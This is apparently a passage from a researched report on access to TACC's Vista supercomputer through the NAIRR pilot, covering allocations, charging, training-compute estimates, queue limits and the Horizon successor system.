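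Horizon's opening date is more certain than TACC's announcements suggest. In July 2026 TACC wrote that the GPU racks were "operational" and forecast that Horizon would "soon begin early operations". On 10 August, 3,072 of the 4,000 GPUs had passed their tests, and Stanzione said that TACC was "just letting the earliest of early users on". He also warned that some file systems would have to be wiped again because of the cooling problems. *Horizon Opens to Early Users* (Yarbrough, 2026) reports that TACC opened the system more widely to early users on 17 November. TACC's guide, updated on 25 November, still describes full production as in the future.

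In November Horizon ranked 24th on the TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers, with 132 petaflops in the Linpack test. The university said that TACC "continues to be home" to the country's fastest academic machine, but TACC had lost that position by June, when the highest-ranked US academic system was VISION at Texas A&M University, in 66th place, according to Texas A&M Stories' *Texas A&M supercomputer named most powerful among US universities* (2026).

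Horizon's expected peak has fallen during development. The Next Platform reported in 2025 that the figure had dropped from 400 petaflops to 300. Yarbrough gives 140 petaflops for the GPUs and a projected 180 for the whole machine, while TACC's guide gives 160 for the GPUs. Even 180 is less than five times Frontera's peak. TACC still promises ten times Frontera's simulation speed, and Stanzione expects most programs to gain even more. Such gains are possible because many programs depend more on memory speed than on peak arithmetic speed, but tests on the finished machine will have to confirm them.

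The Vera nodes are the least certain part of Horizon. TACC expects them in early 2027, and its guide lists 4,752 nodes with 9,504 processors in total. In July, however, TACC mentioned only 8,000 processors. The price of the memory for these nodes had risen from $9.5 million to $95 million in eight months. TACC may have reduced the order, though it has not said so, or 8,000 may be a rough number.

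TACC does not appear to have announced a closing date for Vista, or any plan for it once Horizon is in full production. Closing Vista before the Vera nodes arrive would make little sense, because the GG nodes are the closest thing TACC has to them. Once they arrive, Vista could still be useful for GPU jobs that do not need a four-GPU node, if someone pays to keep it running.

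## Who gets time on Vista and what an allocation buys

Academic researchers get free time on Vista by applying for an allocation, which is a grant of computing time to a named project. Where they apply depends mainly on where they work. Most researchers outside the University of Texas now apply through the NAIRR pilot.

### The NAIRR pilot

NSF and other federal agencies launched the pilot on 24 January 2024, after work by a task force that began in 2020. It gives US researchers, teachers and students access to computing, data and AI models that their own institutions may not be able to afford. Government-funded centres provide supercomputers, and companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI contribute cloud computing or access to their models.

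TACC joined the pilot at the start with Frontera and a smaller system, Lonestar6. Vista did not exist yet, but Stanzione said the country could expect more AI machines from "the NSF and UT Austin's investments in AI". This is consistent with Ruhela's later account that the NSF and UT Austin both paid for Vista.

In September 2024, TACC promised NAIRR users time on Vista, and the machine was on NAIRR's list by September 2025. The start date of the first NAIRR project on Vista does not appear to be public.

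### The routes to Vista

TACC sends researchers at the University of Texas and its sister campuses to the Center for Generative AI, and everyone else to NAIRR. The center accepts projects in vision, language, biology and health. It offers up to 1,000 service units (SU) over six months for exploratory work and up to 5,000 SU over three months for standard projects. One SU is one hour on one GH node. Larger requests have no stated limit, but applicants must show that the idea has worked on a smaller scale.

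Until 2025, the Frontera programme was a third route to time on Vista. TACC offered up to 100,000 Vista node-hours to science teams with a strong case for a very large machine, 50,000 to communities working on a shared topic, and 25,000 to teams still adapting their programs. Vista's 600 GH nodes would supply about 5.3 million node-hours a year if they ran continuously, so the largest allocation was almost 2% of a year's GPU time.

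TACC closed all three tracks to new applications as Frontera neared its end. It planned to offer the largest track again on Horizon, and said that in the meantime it would accept requests for "Vista, or on Stampede-3 (through the NSF ACCESS program)". ACCESS is NSF's general programme for time on university supercomputers. When TACC announced Vista in 2023, ACCESS was supposed to be one way to get time on it. The notice doesn't make clear whether researchers could ever apply for Vista that way, but they probably couldn't, because TACC's current instructions name ACCESS only for other systems.

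This leaves a gap for scientists who do not use AI. The Frontera programme supported "big science" in any field, but NAIRR requires an AI component and TACC's call is for AI workloads. A climate modeller in Ohio with a conventional simulation therefore has no standard way to apply for Vista, even for the GG nodes, which suit such programs best. NAIRR welcomes projects that combine simulation with AI, and some of TACC's separate agreements with partner universities and federal agencies may cover Vista.

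### What a NAIRR request involves

*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, a January 2026 presentation by Dahan et al., gives the newest detailed rules. All users, including the lead applicant, must work through an eligible organisation in the United States, but only a few machines require US citizenship. Universities, non-profits, government bodies and small companies with federal grants can apply, according to NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Researchers must make their results openly available and use their computing time within 12 months, up from six months in the first call (NAIRR Pilot, *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions*). NAIRR does not pay for salaries or other research costs, so applicants need other funding for these.

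The proposal is at most three pages long. Applicants spend about a page on the scientific goal and another on how much computing they need, then describe the technical support they want and the team's experience. At least two reviewers judge whether the project fits NAIRR's priorities, which include scientific discovery, open-source AI, and the security and interpretability of models. They also judge whether the method is feasible, whether the team knows how to carry it out and is ready to start, and whether the project needs NAIRR's machines and the team has justified the amount of computing it requests.

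Many applicants get the last part wrong. Michael and Middelkoop reproduce a request for 18,000 node-hours on Lonestar6, or 72,000 GPU-hours, since each GPU node has four GPUs. The earlier experiments in the request add up to no more than 5,600 GPU-hours, and the applicants did not explain the difference. In another request, which Michael and Middelkoop rate as excellent, the team had measured one training run at about 500 hours on an A100, the NVIDIA GPU before Hopper, and planned 200 such runs, for a total of 100,000 A100-hours. The team also reported that an H100 was about twice as fast, so the same plan would use roughly 50,000 SU on Vista.

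A committee with a representative from every provider then matches the successful projects to machines. It can reduce the amount requested or choose a different machine, so a researcher who asks for Vista may be assigned a machine in Illinois or California. NAIRR promises a decision within three months, and setting up access takes another one to three weeks. Applicants are told to apply only when they are ready to start immediately, but they may wait almost four months.

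Start-up projects last up to three months on a single machine. Applicants need only fill in an online form, with an optional page of description, and they get an answer within two weeks. Teams mainly use these projects to measure how long a program takes to run, so that they can include the measurements in a full proposal.

Teachers can apply for time for courses and short training events. The instructor or an assistant has to be the students' main source of technical help. In a sample request, 150 students each need a large GPU, or at least half of an A100, for ten hours a week over two weeks, or 3,000 GPU-hours in total. Vista would be wasteful for this course because TACC never divides a node between users, so a student who needed only half of an A100 would take up a whole GH node.

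### Vista's share of NAIRR's GPUs

Dahan and colleagues list five government-funded systems in NAIRR with H100-class GPUs:

| System | H100-class GPUs |
|---|---|
| TACC Vista | 608 |
| NCSA DeltaAI | 456 |
| SDSC Expanse AI | 136 |
| PSC Bridges-2 | 80 |
| Purdue Anvil AI | 80 |

Vista has 608 of the 1,360 GPUs on the list, or 45% (44% using the more common figure of 600 for Vista). The list had not changed since September 2025. It leaves out the companies' GPUs, but NVIDIA, Amazon and Google had all paused their cloud offers by January 2026, which made the public machines more important.

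The 45% is a share of installed GPUs, and NAIRR users get only part of Vista's time. TACC and NSF do not appear to have published how much of that time they reserve for NAIRR, how many NAIRR projects have run on Vista or how many node-hours those projects received. NAIRR's website lists individual awards with their machines, so someone could at least count the projects.

Demand for GPU time through the pilot is far greater than Vista could meet alone. OpenMined, a non-profit partner, reported in *One Year In* that requests totaled 100 million GPU-hours after about a year of the pilot. Vista's 600 GPUs would need 19 years to supply that, even with no other users. Some of those requests were surely inflated, as the Lonestar6 example suggests, and many would have been for other kinds of GPU.

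### How TACC charges for a job

TACC charges allocations for node-hours at the rates below and counts every job as at least a quarter of an hour. Beyond that minimum, it charges for the time a job runs, not the time the user requested.

| Queue | Most nodes per job | Longest job | Most nodes per user | SU per node-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GH | 64 | 48 hours | 192 | 1 |
| GH development | 8 | 2 hours | 8 | 1 |
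| GG | 32 | 48 hours | 128 | 0.33 |

TACC's guide gives the example of a job that runs on four GH nodes for five minutes. With the quarter-hour minimum, the charge is 4 × 0.25 × 1 = 1 SU. The guide prints 0.5 SU, which is almost certainly a mistake, perhaps left over from a different rate or number of nodes. The job uses only a third of a node-hour, so the minimum triples the charge. Someone with many five-minute tests can reduce the charge for them by up to two-thirds by running them one after another in a single job.

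### What the largest ordinary job can train

The largest job that the GH queue allows, 64 GH nodes for 48 hours, uses 3,072 SU, more than half of a standard award from the Center for Generative AI.

Each GPU has a peak of 990 teraflops in FP16 for normal training. Suppose the program achieves 40% of that, a good result for a large model:

3,072 hours × 3,600 seconds × 396 × 10^12 operations per second ≈ 4.4 × 10^21 operations

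The usual estimate for training a language model is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are for making a prediction, and about four are for working out how to correct the parameter. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs 42 billion operations per token, and the job could train it on about 100 billion tokens.

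Researchers in France trained Lucie, an open model of the same size, on the H100s of the Jean Zay supercomputer. They used 574,564 GPU-hours for about 2.3 trillion tokens, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026). That is 4 million tokens per GPU-hour, compared with 34 million in the calculation above. Test runs and restarts may account for some of the difference, but a team can't take 40% for granted. At Lucie's rate, the largest Vista job would process only about 12 billion tokens.

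Training all of Lucie on Vista would take about 68,000 SU at 40% of peak and 575,000 SU at the rate the French team achieved. The old Frontera programme's limit of 100,000 node-hours would have covered only the lower figure. An academic team with a large allocation could perhaps train a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch if its software were very efficient. Adapting an existing model takes far less computing and is a more realistic use of a few thousand SU.

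Some public machines are much larger than Vista. Switzerland's Alps, which researchers used to train the open Apertus models, has 10,752 GH200 superchips, 18 times as many as Vista, according to *Apertus* (2025). Company clusters are larger still. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cites a report that xAI's Colossus came online with 100,000 H100s and that xAI planned to double that number. At its original size, Colossus could supply 3,072 GPU-hours in less than two minutes, and companies have built bigger clusters since.

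### AI research on Vista

Plenty of useful AI research needs only a tiny part of such a job. *Walk fast but be careful* (2026) studies masked diffusion models, which generate a sequence by filling in blanks, often several at once. Training each of the paper's small models took about half an hour on one GH node and used about half an SU. One set of tests took roughly three GPU-hours in total.

A sample of Vista's queue in TACC's guide also consists mainly of small jobs. The six running in the ordinary GH queue used between one and eight nodes each. Judging by their names, the running and waiting jobs probably include language-model tests, reinforcement learning and protein simulation. Six jobs are too few to represent the whole machine, but they are consistent with many groups using Vista for modest experiments.

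It is hard to say which published results came from NAIRR time on Vista. *Walk fast but be careful* names the machine in its account of the computing but not the programme that granted the time, which the researchers could have obtained outside NAIRR. The best-documented results from Vista, on storm surges, materials and large molecules, mostly concern simulation programs and give little evidence of what NAIRR's AI projects achieved.

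### Waiting times and the 48-hour limit

Stanzione reported in May 2026 that users of TACC's systems complain most about waiting for their jobs to start, and that the 48-hour limit is also among their five most common complaints. This covers all of TACC's systems, so it may not reflect the views of Vista's users. Vista's main GH queue was nearly full in another sample from the guide, with 572 of its 576 nodes in use and four free.

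Stanzione replied that short waits would be too expensive. Users submit 477 jobs an hour to TACC's four largest systems. If each ran for 48 hours, TACC would have to run about 23,000 at once to avoid any waiting. He estimated that this would take 80,000 servers, $2 billion of hardware and five times the electricity the whole university uses. Doubling the time limit would double the number of servers.

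The calculation exaggerates the problem, because many jobs finish long before the limit. A fairer estimate would use the average job length, which Stanzione did not give. He is still right about the basic trade-off. TACC keeps its machines almost completely full, which makes each hour cheap but means that jobs have to queue.

Users can work around the 48-hour limit by saving their progress to a file and submitting a second job that continues from there. The scheduler can hold the second job until the first has finished. This works well for training AI models, since most training software can save its progress, but the next job may have to wait for nodes. At the French team's rate, training Lucie on 64 nodes would take 187 full-length jobs in a row, or more than a year, not counting waits. The same user could run three jobs of that size at once, but a single training run could not easily spread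 across them.

### NAIRR after the pilot

The pilot was due to expire in January 2026 (GovExec, 2026), but NAIRR continued. On 1 September 2026, NSF announced an operations center to turn NAIRR into a lasting service. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead the new center with TACC as its partner, and NSF will provide $35 million over five years, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). By the time of the announcement, the pilot had served about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states, and NSF counts more than 800 research projects.

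The new center will use the money to run the programme, which includes building a single website for applications, training and supporting users, and coordinating the organisations that provide computing. Its $7 million a year could not also pay for many GPUs, so NAIRR users will still depend on machines that NSF, universities and companies fund separately, including Vista.

The award lasts five years, so several reports go a little too far in calling NAIRR permanent. FedScoop's *NSF announces up to $35 million to stand up AI research resource* also noted that Congress had not authorised a full-scale NAIRR when NSF invited bids for the center in 2025.

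Vista's importance to NAIRR will probably shrink as Horizon opens. *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), published by Granted, a company that sells grant-writing software, describes a NAIRR partnership that gives selected teams access to thousands of newer GPUs at the Leadership-Class Computing Facility. Horizon has 4,000 GPUs, nearly three times as many as the five H100-class systems on NAIRR's list combined. The effect on ordinary applicants depends on how many teams NSF and TACC admit and how much of Horizon's time they reserve for those teams.
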